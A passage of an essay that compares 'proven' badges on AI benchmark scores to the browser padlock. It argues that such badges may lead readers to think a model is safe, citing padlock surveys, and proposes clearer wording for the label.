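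The closest parallel is the padlock that web browsers displayed beside a site's address. It too accurately showed the result of a cryptographic check, which was that outsiders couldn't read or alter the data travelling between the browser and the site. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 people and found that 89% misunderstood its meaning. Google explains that users often took the padlock to mean that the site itself was trustworthy, but a fraudulent shop can also have a secure connection. Similarly, an unsafe model can have a genuine test score.

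Similarly, a badge reading "proven" beside the 82% could lead readers to think someone had proved the model safe. The badge could also make the 96 other claims seem more credible, even if the company had chosen which four to prove. Since an audit can make an uninformative profit figure look useful, a proof might do the same for a weak benchmark.

There is some evidence against this worry. In the FinBot experiment, a computer-checked proof did not make people trust the automated adviser more. Many people may also overlook a badge, since only 23% to 44% of padlock survey respondents mentioned the icon when asked to judge whether a site was trustworthy. But the FinBot participants had read an explanation of what the proof did and didn't cover, which a small badge would leave out.

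According to Thurrott, Google replaced the padlock icon in Chrome with a neutral settings symbol after the FBI and other organisations had warned people that a padlock doesn't make a site safe. An AI company could avoid a similar misunderstanding by leaving out the word "proven" and writing beside the score, for example, "A signed record confirms that the model got this score on this test, but not that the test measures safety."
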